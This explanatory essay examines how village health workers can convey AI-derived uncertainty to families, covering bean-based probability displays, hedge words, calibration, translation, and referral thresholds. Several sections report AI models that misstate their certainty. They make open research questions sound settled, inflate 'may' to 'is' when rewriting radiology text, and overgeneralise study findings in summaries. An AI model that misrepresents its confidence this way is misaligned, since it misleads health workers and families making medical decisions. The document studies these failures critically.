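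Stories can be told without paper or arithmetic, and they may change beliefs more than figures do. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with Malawians aged 45 and over, who greatly underestimated how long people now live. Participants watched three videos about why Malawians live longer, then saw pictures showing the survival chances of people of their own age and sex. A year later, they rated a healthy person's chance of surviving five years 6.1% higher than the comparison group did, from a starting level of about 70%.

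If the statistics had caused the change, people whose beliefs were furthest from the truth should have changed them the most. They did not, and Ciancio and colleagues infer that the story probably had more influence than the statistics. But everyone in the treatment group got both, so the trial cannot directly separate their effects. A story also tends to push beliefs in one direction. It can convince a mother that fevers are dangerous, or that they pass, but it is a poor way to tell her that one in ten is serious.

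The participants did not become more hopeful about their own survival, either after two weeks or after a year. Ciancio and colleagues suggest that people know more about their own health and hold traditional beliefs about it, so general information changes their expectations less. Similarly, a mother might accept that one feverish child in ten is seriously ill and still feel sure about her own. She may be right, since she has watched the child all day.

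A worker without paper can use words, spoken counts, objects or a story. The evidence is strongest for objects combined with a short explanation and a practice question, although none of these trials compared beans directly with a spoken "1 in 10". The bean questions used in India took five minutes on average, including the practice. That is long for a busy health worker, but she would need only one question, and families would already know the method on her next visit.

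Ten beans are too few to show a rare danger. A risk of 1 in 50 rounds down to zero beans, and the Malawian interviewers had defined an empty plate as certainty that the event would not happen. For a rare vaccine side effect, the worker would need a different comparison, such as one child among all the children in several villages.

### "One in ten", said three ways

In the fever example, the model estimates a 1 in 10 chance of serious illness. This table lists possible misunderstandings, and no trial has measured how often they occur with this message.

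| What the worker says or does | What the mother could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| "There is a 10% chance that it is serious." | The number describes how high the fever is, or how bad the illness is. |
| "Of ten children like yours, one has something serious." | A neighbour's child was the unlucky one last week, so hers is safe. |
| She lays out ten beans, one of them dark. | The illness is a matter of luck, and nothing she does will change it. |

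A percentage is probably the worst way to express uncertainty to a listener with little schooling. If a health worker could mistake the jaundice app's "95%" for a body temperature, a mother with less schooling is at least as likely to make such a mistake.

The phrase "of ten children" is easier to picture, but it can lead a listener to think of ten particular children. If she pictures the ten youngest in her hamlet, she may believe that one of them must fall seriously ill and that the rest are then protected. The health worker can prevent some of this misunderstanding by saying that in some villages two in ten fall seriously ill and in others none do.

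The beans make the proportion visible, but they look like a game, and the mother, unlike a gambler, can find out more. To show this, the worker could borrow from the chip task by mixing the beans, closing her hand on one and explaining that the illness is already one kind or the other, just as the bean is already light or dark. If the child stops drinking, that is like feeling the bean's skin and judging that it is probably the dark one. This idea is untested, but Maya adults without schooling managed the reasoning behind it.

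### Why "likely" means different things

Words such as "probably" are the easiest way to express uncertainty aloud, but their meaning is the hardest to pin down. Delavande and Kohler used beans partly because people differ over what counts as "very likely", so two people who give the same answer in words may act differently. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites research that found large differences in how experts and the public understand such words. It also notes that people with low numeracy often misinterpret numbers, so replacing every word with a figure would also cause misunderstanding.

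Part of the reason is that listeners interpret a vague word according to what they already expect. A farmer told that rain is "likely" probably imagines a higher chance in June than in January. Severity may matter as well. A mother may dismiss "a small chance" of a rash but see "a small chance" of death as a serious threat. Speakers also use these words to be polite. If a worker says that an illness is "perhaps" serious, the family can't tell whether she is unsure or is breaking bad news gently.

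Translation can change how certain a statement sounds. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had models choose from seven expressions, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Translating such a scale requires seven everyday phrases in the other language, in the same order and about equally spaced. If a language has only two common phrases for the upper part of the scale, "likely" and "very likely" may come out the same. A translation can also make a statement sound less certain than the original, as did the Hindi word that made one health worker think of prophecy. When a model's English answer goes through translation software and then through a worker who speaks a local dialect, the strength of "probably" can change at either step.

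Pairing the word with something countable reduces misunderstanding. In the Malawi script, one or two beans meant an event was "not likely to happen but it is still possible". A worker could say the same of the fever while pointing to the single dark bean, so that the mother could check what "not likely" meant.

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Some health workers fear that families will stop believing them if they sound unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports the best-known test of this fear. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some versions included a statement of uncertainty, either as a numerical range or in words. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only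 a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

Listeners learn from a range how far off the figure could be. If they hear only "We are not sure", they have to guess, and some may conclude that the speaker knows nothing or is hiding something. In the fever example, the health worker might say "one child in ten, perhaps two" and slide a second bean forward to show the higher figure.

It is far from certain that ranges would have the same advantage in a village. The participants read the messages, so the results do not cover people who cannot read, and none of the samples was chosen for low literacy. A range also gives the listener an extra number to understand. For someone who has trouble comparing proportions, "between 5 and 20 in 100" could be more confusing than "I don't know exactly".

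The facts in those experiments also had little bearing on what the participants would do in the next few hours. A mother listening to a health worker she knows may be deciding whether to borrow money for a trip to the clinic. The closest evidence from such a setting concerns the ASHAs, who found ASHABot's other answers more believable because it sometimes replied "I don't know". But they were judging a machine, and a family might be less forgiving of a neighbour who is expected to know the answer as part of her job.

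*Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence that patients mistake a model's confident tone for accuracy and may then follow wrong or incomplete advice. If a worker repeats that tone, the family may make the same mistake.

A small fall in trust may do no harm if a mother doubts only a diagnosis that was a guess. It does harm if she also begins to doubt the health worker, so a trial in villages would need to measure trust in the diagnosis and trust in the worker separately.

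## Does the model's wording carry its uncertainty in the first place?

A health worker cannot pass on uncertainty that the answer on her phone does not express. The model has some internal confidence in its answer, which shows in how often it would give the same answer if asked again. It words the answer with or without a hedge, and the worker infers from that wording how sure the model is. The retelling experiments began with recordings in which the speaker's doubt was easy to hear, but an AI answer may not express the model's uncertainty at all.

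### Calibration, with numbers

Researchers measure calibration by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about childhood fevers. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The less confident answers are perfectly calibrated, while the more confident ones overstate their reliability by 15 percentage points. The usual summary measure averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

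expected calibration error = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

A model can get a perfect score of zero without helping the worker decide which answers to check. In this example 69 of the 100 answers are right, so a model that attached "69% sure" to every answer would score zero. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that the model assigns more confidence to a correct answer than to an incorrect one.

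Internal confidence is harder to observe than stated confidence. Researchers can read the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If the model answers that a fever is viral nine times out of ten, its internal confidence is about 90%. Neither method proves that the answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly.

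### Do hedges follow internal confidence?

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They allowed for models using hedges differently from people. If a model always wrote "perhaps" where a person would write "almost certainly", the word would still be informative. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences that contained it. If a model writes "probably" in four sentences, with internal confidence of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, then "probably" stands for 75%.

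These values were fairly stable within one set of questions. On new questions of the same kind, they differed from the model's internal confidence by 8 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 29 points on a different set of questions. A worker who learns what "probably" means in a chatbot's answers about vaccines may therefore misread it in an answer about skin rashes. The values also fell within a narrow range, so different hedges often indicated similar confidence.

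Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of this agreement came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order, fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It did not fall for one small model. A worker can probably learn more from whether a sentence contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains. But the models had instructions to hedge when uncertain, so an unhedged sentence may mean less in an everyday answer than it did in this test.

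A model's ordinary answers can also blur a judgement that it would state clearly if asked directly. For *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions that had been open until newly accepted conference papers answered them. Zyskind asked six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had studied each question, once for an ordinary reply and once for a plain yes or no. In its yes-or-no answers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary replies, a gap of 90 percentage points. The gap for the other five models was at least 30 points. In a wider comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately and had larger gaps.

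The models erred mostly by making open questions seem closer to settled than they were. When a question had already been studied and the models had the paper that answered it, they reported this clearly in 88% to 100% of replies. When the question was open, they tended to describe related work at length and suggest that most of the research had been done. These replies contained many hedges, but the hedges obscured a clear judgement instead of expressing a doubtful one. No patients or farmers were involved, so applying this finding to health or farming advice is an inference. If a health worker asks whether a herbal remedy is safe in pregnancy and nobody has tested it, a reply about studies of similar plants could leave her thinking that the evidence is nearly complete.

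### Words for risk and words for weak evidence

A model's task is simpler when another program supplies the probability, because the model only has to put the number into words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues simulated predictions about events such as floods, cancer and severe drug reactions. Each prediction had a likelihood and a notional sample size of 50 to 950 cases, which determined how firm the prediction was. Nine models each chose one expression for how likely the event was and another, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain", for how firm the prediction was. The calibration score ran from 0 to 1 and was higher when models used stronger words for higher values and drew on the whole list of expressions.

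GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and the next best models scored 0.78 and 0.70. No model scored above 0.40 on firmness, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models kept using "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whatever the numbers were. Stating the likelihood and sample size outright in the prompt did not help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than working out the statistics.

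In the fever example, GPT-5.4 would probably use a suitable word for 1 in 10. But it might call the figure "somewhat certain" whether it came from forty children in a city hospital or several hundred at village clinics. Asking again, as some health workers planned to do with the pneumonia app, would not reveal this problem, because GPT-5.4 always produced the same words for the same input.

The low scores partly reflect how Cerda-Mardini and colleagues defined firmness. When they used the spread of the prediction instead of the notional sample size, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Models also score lower if they avoid extreme words, though avoiding them may be sensible when the subject is cancer.

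### The same doubt in another language

Many intermediaries read the model's answer in a language other than English, or translate it. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) studied the model's internal confidence, the confidence it expresses in words, and how confident those words seem, in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. They gave small and medium-sized open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language and compared the models' internal confidence with the hedges and percentages the models wrote.

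The models' internal word probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, then hedges, then stated percentages. Some information about the models' reliability seems to be lost when they express it in words or figures. In a smaller test with open-ended questions, which are closer to what a health worker types, hedges did slightly better than internal word probabilities, but both had very large calibration errors (0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for word probabilities).

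Calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, where the difference could have been due to chance. Lower accuracy in the other languages did not fully explain the gap. A Hindi-speaking worker therefore has less reason than an English-speaking one to rely on the model's confidence.

Terranova and colleagues also asked native speakers how confident the model seemed in answers with different hedges. Compared with English speakers, Hindi and Italian speakers thought the model sounded more confident when it used the weakest expressions, and Japanese speakers thought it sounded less confident when it used the strongest. Averaged over all the expressions, Hindi speakers gave a range of 39% to 68%, while English speakers gave 39% to 61%.

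These differences are only suggestive. A language model, GPT-5 mini, wrote the hedged answers, and native speakers did not check all seven languages beforehand, so the Hindi phrases may simply have been stronger than the English ones. The Hindi figures come from seven people, after the researchers excluded three others who read clearly strong or weak expressions very differently from what was intended. Excluding them may have removed careless answers, but it could also have hidden real disagreement. All seven languages have plenty of text for training models, but Chichewa, which the support agent in Malawi used, has far less, so models may hedge less reliably in it.

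### From "may" to "is"

Models also rewrite text, and each rewrite can change how certain the text sounds. A worker might ask for a simpler version of an answer, and some services, such as the farm chatbot described earlier, rewrite answers automatically.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured the effect of such rewriting. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is

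δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A δ of zero means the rewrite preserved the source's certainty. A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source, which is called certainty inflation, and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. If "this may be pneumonia" has a certainty of 0.5 and "this is pneumonia" has a certainty of 0.95, rewriting the first sentence as the second gives a δ of +0.45.

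Scoring each text separately tends to miss small differences, so the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini compare the source and the rewrite side by side, without telling it which was which. It rated each pair on a five-point scale, from the first text being clearly more certain to the second being clearly more certain. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the two judgements pointed in opposite directions. The main measure is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ.

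To check the judge, Belem and colleagues collected ratings of 240 pairs from 129 people. The people often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 1 is full agreement. The judge's ratings correlated with the group's average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. So the judge is at least as good as one person at this task, but people find the task hard. Large differences between models or tasks are more trustworthy than the judge's rating of any one sentence, and some of the changes it counted may be too slight for many readers to notice.

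Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that expressed more or less certainty than the source.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
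| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The highest figure, 75%, comes from rewriting findings as news. Claude and Gemini often replaced the scientists' cautious phrasing with journalists' verbs such as "discovered". Human writers reporting the same findings as news changed the certainty in about 24% of cases, though they had more context and different aims.

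Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science, but raised it three times as often on radiology. Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it on radiology. The imbalance was greatest in radiology, where it could do the most harm. With some exceptions, models made 25% to 30% of the uncertain radiology sentences sound surer, but made fewer than 16% of the confident ones sound less sure.

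#### Simplifying for patients

Of these tasks, simplifying radiology sentences for patients is the closest to what intermediaries do when they pass on AI output. The models did better at it than at rewriting science, but they still made 12.5% to 26.8% of sentences sound more or less certain than the radiologist had been. The main results give the direction of the changes only for both radiology tasks combined, so it is unclear what share of the simplified sentences became too confident.

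The rate in ordinary use could be lower, because half of the sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty. When the models rewrote whole radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of the sentences that could be matched to the original changed in certainty. Nobody has checked that measurement against human ratings as thoroughly. It also leaves out sentences that couldn't be matched, so a warning that disappeared completely would not count, although losing it would matter more to a family than having "probably" replaced by a stronger word.

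#### Several rewrites in a row

Repeated rewriting made medical text steadily more certain. Each model paraphrased a radiology sentence, then its own paraphrase, for up to five rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain hardly changed for any model. In scientific text, most of the change happened in the first round. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific text, so later rewrites had more left to remove.

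A health service could easily build a chain like this without noticing, by having software draft an answer, shorten it, simplify it and translate it. The experiment repeated one task with one model, so it cannot show how much certainty a chain of different tasks would add. Any certainty the software adds comes before people retell the answer and leave out doubts themselves.

#### Larger models and better instructions

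Larger models do not reliably preserve certainty better. In news rewriting, the share of sentences whose certainty changed was 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but in radiology paraphrasing it fell only from 29.1% to 27.4%. The full GPT-5.4 changed certainty in news rewrites slightly more often than GPT-5.4-nano did, though it raised certainty less often.

Instructions helped more but did not solve the problem. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the source's certainty. Averaged over the five models, the three instructions together cut the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the source's certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of news rewrites that did so from 64.3% to 41.9%. Only the instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common.

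If 20 of 100 rewrites sound too sure and 20 sound too doubtful, the errors cancel out on average, but 40 families still hear advice that sounds more or less certain than it should. The researchers tested these instructions only on scientific text, so their effect on simplified medical text is unknown.

All of these tests were in English, and languages differ in how they hedge. A small study suggests that rewriting can strip out everyday hedges in Japanese too. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026), an older and fairly small model summarised 74 long medical YouTube videos, most of which contained misinformation. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I wonder", fell from about 46 to 9 per 1,000 words. Words of certainty also became rarer, so the summaries read more like neutral explanations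 than confident claims. A second model, which judged whether the videos were misleading, missed one of the 64 misleading ones when it had the full transcript and 32 when it had only the summary. Wake and colleagues did not test whether the summaries also misled human readers.

### From one study to everyone

A summary can keep every hedge in its source and still overstate the findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries drew conclusions about a whole category instead of the people studied, reported results in the present tense instead of the past, or made recommendations where the source only described a result.

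In one example, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option". A health worker who read only the summary would not learn the dose, how long the trial lasted or what the drug was compared with.

Among the newer models, Llama 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek produced broad conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the abstracts did, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models stayed closest to the originals, with a difference of at most 20 points. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

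Some of these changes are harmless. Turning "did not increase" into "does not increase" counts as an overgeneralisation, but the present tense is reasonable when a result is well established. Changes from a description to a recommendation seem more likely to affect what a worker tells a family, but they were much rarer in the models for which the paper gives a breakdown.

The models are also old. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Claude 2 in early 2024, and tested ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek in March 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from late 2026. The closest newer evidence is Zyskind's finding that current models exaggerate how much of a question a cited paper covers. For the newly accepted papers, 34 of the models' 43 claims of a near match were wrong. When the models checked the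 cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims, so they could recognise most of the errors.

In the older test, the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training rewards confident and widely applicable answers, but they did not test this. They found far fewer broad conclusions when they set the models to produce their least random output, whereas Belem and colleagues found that the same kind of setting increased changes in certainty. Claude's good record did not extend to Claude Haiku 4.5, which was among the worst at rewriting findings as news. A developer would have to test the particular model, setting and instruction on the kind of text that workers will read.

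### Caveats that fit every answer

Models can also express doubt so routinely that it carries no information. But the bluntest form, a disclaimer that the model is not a doctor, has become uncommon. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, and in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer.

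Advice to consult a professional is now the standard caveat. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. Only 11% contained a disclaimer about the model's qualifications, though one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, included one in about nine answers out of ten. But 85% recommended consulting a professional, rising to 95% when the person asking was a patient or a relative. A language model classified the answers and may have overcounted, since human coders found the recommendation in 74% of a sample in which the model found it in 85%.

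A phrase that appears in 95% of answers can hardly help a worker decide which families to refer. Suppose that 10% of her questions concern someone who really needs a clinician, and that the model recommends one every time in those cases. If the recommendation appears in 95% of all answers, then after reading it she should put the chance that this person needs a clinician at

0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 10.5%

A village health worker learns almost nothing from the sentence advising professional help, and if she skips it from then on, she will usually be right. Most of the cases Flathers and colleagues used described conditions for which professional help is reasonable, so their 95% figure is not evidence of needless referral. But a village health worker's questions are more varied than those cases, and she may be the closest the family can get to a professional.

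There is less evidence that routine caveats teach people to skip them. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) showed short pieces of advice to 52 mostly highly educated people and found no significant effect of the disclaimer's position. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as people who saw one, so the question is unlikely to have measured attention to it. The experiment also did not follow anyone over weeks of use, which is when a health worker would form the habit of skipping caveats.

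Models do write caveats that fit the case. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a sedative that can cause dependence, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or advised against the drug as a first treatment. But a useful warning and a routine one may appear in the same answer and look equally dispensable. The farm chatbot's developers left out the routine advice to consult an expert, which avoids that clutter but also removes the advice from the few answers where the farmer should follow it.

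The caveats also depend on who seems to be asking. In the mental health study, the share of answers that recommended a professional fell from 95% to 66% when the same case was written in a clinician's shorthand, and the models more often gave doses. A community health worker with a few weeks of training might use that shorthand because her forms do, and receive an answer meant for a psychiatrist. The study changed the asker's role and the writing style together, so it cannot show which one made the difference.

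In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, worded in many different ways. The answers had almost no disclaimers, and medically trained reviewers found the facts correct in every answer they checked. But when questions were in less technical and less structured language, the answers left out more of the important content, including the limits of what is safe and what to do next. A worker who types a question the way her neighbours would ask it may therefore get an answer that leaves out the sign to watch for, and she couldn't tell from the screen that it was missing.

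## Should doubt be passed on, or turned into an instruction?

Even when a model's answer expresses uncertainty well and the health worker understands it, she has to decide what to tell the family. She could tell the mother how uncertain the answer is and let her decide. She could give an action rule, which replaces the uncertainty with a condition for acting, such as "go to the clinic today if he stops drinking". She could weigh the uncertainty herself and pass on only her conclusion. Or she could play the model's own answer aloud for the mother.

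The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for passing on conclusions without the evidence behind them. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) repeats their example of an office that turns a mass of questionnaire data into a few tables and circulates only the tables. Absorption is often sensible, because nobody has time to read all the questionnaires. But the people who receive the tables can hardly check them, so they have to rely on their confidence in the source and what they know of its biases. A mother can judge her health worker in this way, but not a language model.

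Hansen and Borch drew on 182 interviews with people in finance, 45 of whom had used machine learning at work. The models turned noisy market data into usable predictions, but users often could not explain how a model had reached them. This replaced uncertainty about the market with uncertainty about the model. When a health worker relays a model's answer, the model has already condensed its evidence into that answer, and the worker condenses it again into advice. A mother who hears "it's only a virus" therefore has to trust both the model and the worker. Some of the uncertainty has to be left out, since families do not want to hear the studies behind the advice. How much can acceptably be left out depends on the decision the family faces.

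### How small a chance is worth a trip?

Let p be the chance that the child is seriously ill, B the net benefit of referring a sick child to a clinic, and C the cost of referring a well one. If a worker refers every child like this one, a share p of the families gain B and the rest lose C. Referral is better on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits this rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who introduced it in 1975 for decisions about medical treatment. The farmer's rule for planting before the monsoon has the same form.

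In the fever example p is 0.10. Suppose that B is 95 and C is 5, on an invented scale that covers health, money and worry. The threshold is 5 / 100, or 5%, so the worker should refer the child. Among 100 such families, ten gain 95 each and ninety lose 5 each, a total gain of 950 against a loss of 450. Now suppose that the road has flooded and the family would have to hire a boat, which raises C to 20. The threshold becomes 20 / 115, or about 17%, and the child should stay at home while the mother watches him. (A sick child's family also has to pay for the boat, so strictly B should fall too. If it falls by the same 15 points, the threshold is 20% and the decision is the same.)

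"It is probably viral" is equally true for both families, so it doesn't show which one should go. The first mother may well stay at home, although she should go. Under a fixed rule, the worker gives one of the families the wrong advice. If she refers every child with such a fever, she sends the second family on a journey that isn't worth making, and if she waits to refer children until they stop drinking, she keeps the first family at home.

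The next table adds a family for whom a needless trip costs 10, and shows what happens if the child stops drinking. It assumes this raises the chance of serious illness to 50%, also an invented figure.

| Cost of a needless trip | Refer if the chance is above | At 10% | At 50%, once the child stops drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | Go | Go |
| 10 | 9.5% | Go, but only just | Go |
| 20 | 17% | Stay and watch | Go |

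At 50%, staying at home is the better choice only if a needless trip costs more than 95. "Go today if he stops drinking" is therefore right for practically every family, and they lose little if they hear the rule without the probability. At 10%, the break-even cost is about 10.6 (95 × 0.10 / 0.90), and the trip will cost some families more than that and others less. The worker then needs to ask what the trip would cost the family, and the family needs to know that a small risk remains.

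Treatment can be justified even when the chance of disease is very low. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) used studies of 5,220 patients to calculate treatment thresholds for rural Burkina Faso. Counting only deaths, they found that a feverish child under five should receive malaria treatment if the chance of malaria was above 0.3%. In the dry season, malaria caused 3.2% of such fevers, so "This is probably not malaria" and "give him malaria medicine" were both correct. A parent who heard only the first would reasonably have concluded that the child needed no medicine.

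When Bisoffi and colleagues included the price of treatment, the threshold depended on how much money they thought it worth spending to prevent a death. At 3,150 euros it was 1.1%, so the child should still be treated. At 525 euros it was 5.4%, which is above 3.2%, so he should not. A better diagnostic model could not settle which of those values to use. (The prices and guidelines are old, and the example is no guide to treatment today.)

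The same reasoning shows when more information is worth having. In the rainy season, malaria caused about 25% of fevers in people aged five and over. Counting only deaths, testing them made sense when that share was between 3% and 61%, because the result could then change the decision. A health worker can choose her follow-up questions the same way. Asking whether the child has passed urine is useful if the answer could move him across the threshold, while asking exactly when the fever began may not be.

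### Telling the family, or giving them a rule

Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that experts should tell decision-makers how strong the evidence is. Otherwise decision-makers have to guess, and if they guess wrong, the experts have failed them. A mother also knows C better than anyone else, because she knows whether there is money for the bus, who would mind the other children and how the clinic treated her last time. If she learns p as well, she can make a decision that fits her household.

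But a mother who hears "one in ten" still has to decide whether that risk is high enough to act on, and nobody has told her the threshold. She may have to explain the figure to her husband that evening, and the forecast experiments suggest that she will leave out how certain it was. Even if she shows him with beans, he still has to work out what one dark bean means for tonight. The worker could instead connect the number to the choice: "One child in ten like yours has something serious. If you can get to the clinic without borrowing money, it is worth going today."

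The mother can follow an action rule without doing any arithmetic, even at night after the health worker has gone home. The World Health Organization and UNICEF use such rules in their protocols for sick children. A health worker who finds that a child cannot drink or breastfeed refers the child urgently, whatever illness she suspects, so the referral is right even if she is wrong about the illness. The people who wrote the protocol already took the uncertainty into account, using evidence from far more children than she will ever see.

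They could not know each family's costs, though, and families consider those costs when deciding whether to follow the rule. *Training programs to improve identification of sick newborns and care-seeking* summarises a study in Uganda by Nalwadda and colleagues, who traced 700 newborns whom community health workers had referred. Caretakers followed 243 of 327 referrals for danger signs (74%), compared with 196 of 373 for immunisation or routine postnatal care (53%). They seem to have responded to the reason as well as the instruction, which supports giving both. The figures don't show why about a quarter did not go even for a danger sign. If some had no way to travel, they needed a second-best plan as well as the instruction to go to the clinic.

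Current AI tools may also be worse at advising on next steps than at stating medical facts. In evaluation sessions that PATH describes with developers of health tools in India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa and Brazil, most of the tools did well on core clinical content but had difficulty giving clear guidance on what to do next. Teams working on maternal health and antibiotic use found that the models did not fully capture local danger signs. A developer who tells a model to give instructions instead of expressing uncertainty may therefore get firm-sounding instructions that omit the most important local danger sign.

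### Leaving it to the worker

The worker can combine the model's estimate with information that neither the model nor the mother has. She has seen the child and other children with the same fever this week, and she knows whether the bus is running. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians usually weigh benefit and harm intuitively rather than by calculation. They may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. An experienced community health worker may well have similar instincts about referral. She can use them only if the model's output shows her how uncertain the estimate is, even if she never tells the family.

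A health worker's judgement depends on knowledge that can fade. *Working with community health workers to improve maternal and newborn health outcomes* reports that in eastern Uganda, 20.8% of workers could name three danger signs in a newborn before training, 85.5% could straight afterwards, and 58.9% could a year later. Knowledge of danger signs in pregnancy held up much better, at 81.9% after a year. An AI model could fill this gap, but a worker won't look something up unless she realises she has forgotten it.

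Little is known about how workers use their discretion in people's homes. *How valid are women's reports of the antenatal health services they receive* calls the evidence on how they counsel during home visits very limited. The worker may also have interests of her own. The Indian government, for example, pays an ASHA for each sterilisation client. Such interests matter more in family planning than in treating a fever, because the woman and the worker may want different outcomes.

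### Who may set the benefit and the cost?

Sehgal and colleagues count an informed refusal of contraception as a legitimate outcome. Their standard is contraceptive autonomy, a woman's ability to make an informed, voluntary decision and act on it. They adopt it partly because of India's history of coercive population control. They also cite research on milder forms of pressure, such as scare tactics and a narrow choice of methods.

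An outsider should not set B and C in the threshold formula here. One woman may easily manage a month without heavy work because her sister will cook, while another would lose her wages. Irregular periods may be a nuisance to one woman but cause an argument at home every month for another. The woman needs accurate information about the chances, and should then weigh the options herself.

This makes it more serious when a worker leaves out an uncertainty. An ASHA who denies that the Antara injection can change a woman's periods in effect leaves one of its drawbacks out of the woman's decision. Another ASHA described exaggerating the harm of an alternative. She had told a family that contraceptive pills can damage the uterus, so the woman should have the operation, which made sterilisation look like the only sensible choice. An AI model that gave her better arguments for sterilisation could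 make her counselling worse, even if every sentence it wrote was accurate.

Most of the ASHAs in the simulated calls never asked what the caller herself wanted. Fifteen of the 20 calls ended with the caller left to sort things out at home, with no next step or offer of further contact. One ASHA did better by saying, "If you want, make me talk to them," which let the caller decide whether to involve her mother-in-law. Agreement within the family would not have answered that question, because a husband and his mother can agree on something the woman does not want.

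Djulbegovic and colleagues account for such preferences by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight that expresses how much the patient minds that harm compared with the disease. Doubling the weight doubles the threshold. A model could do this calculation instantly, but the weight has to come from the patient.

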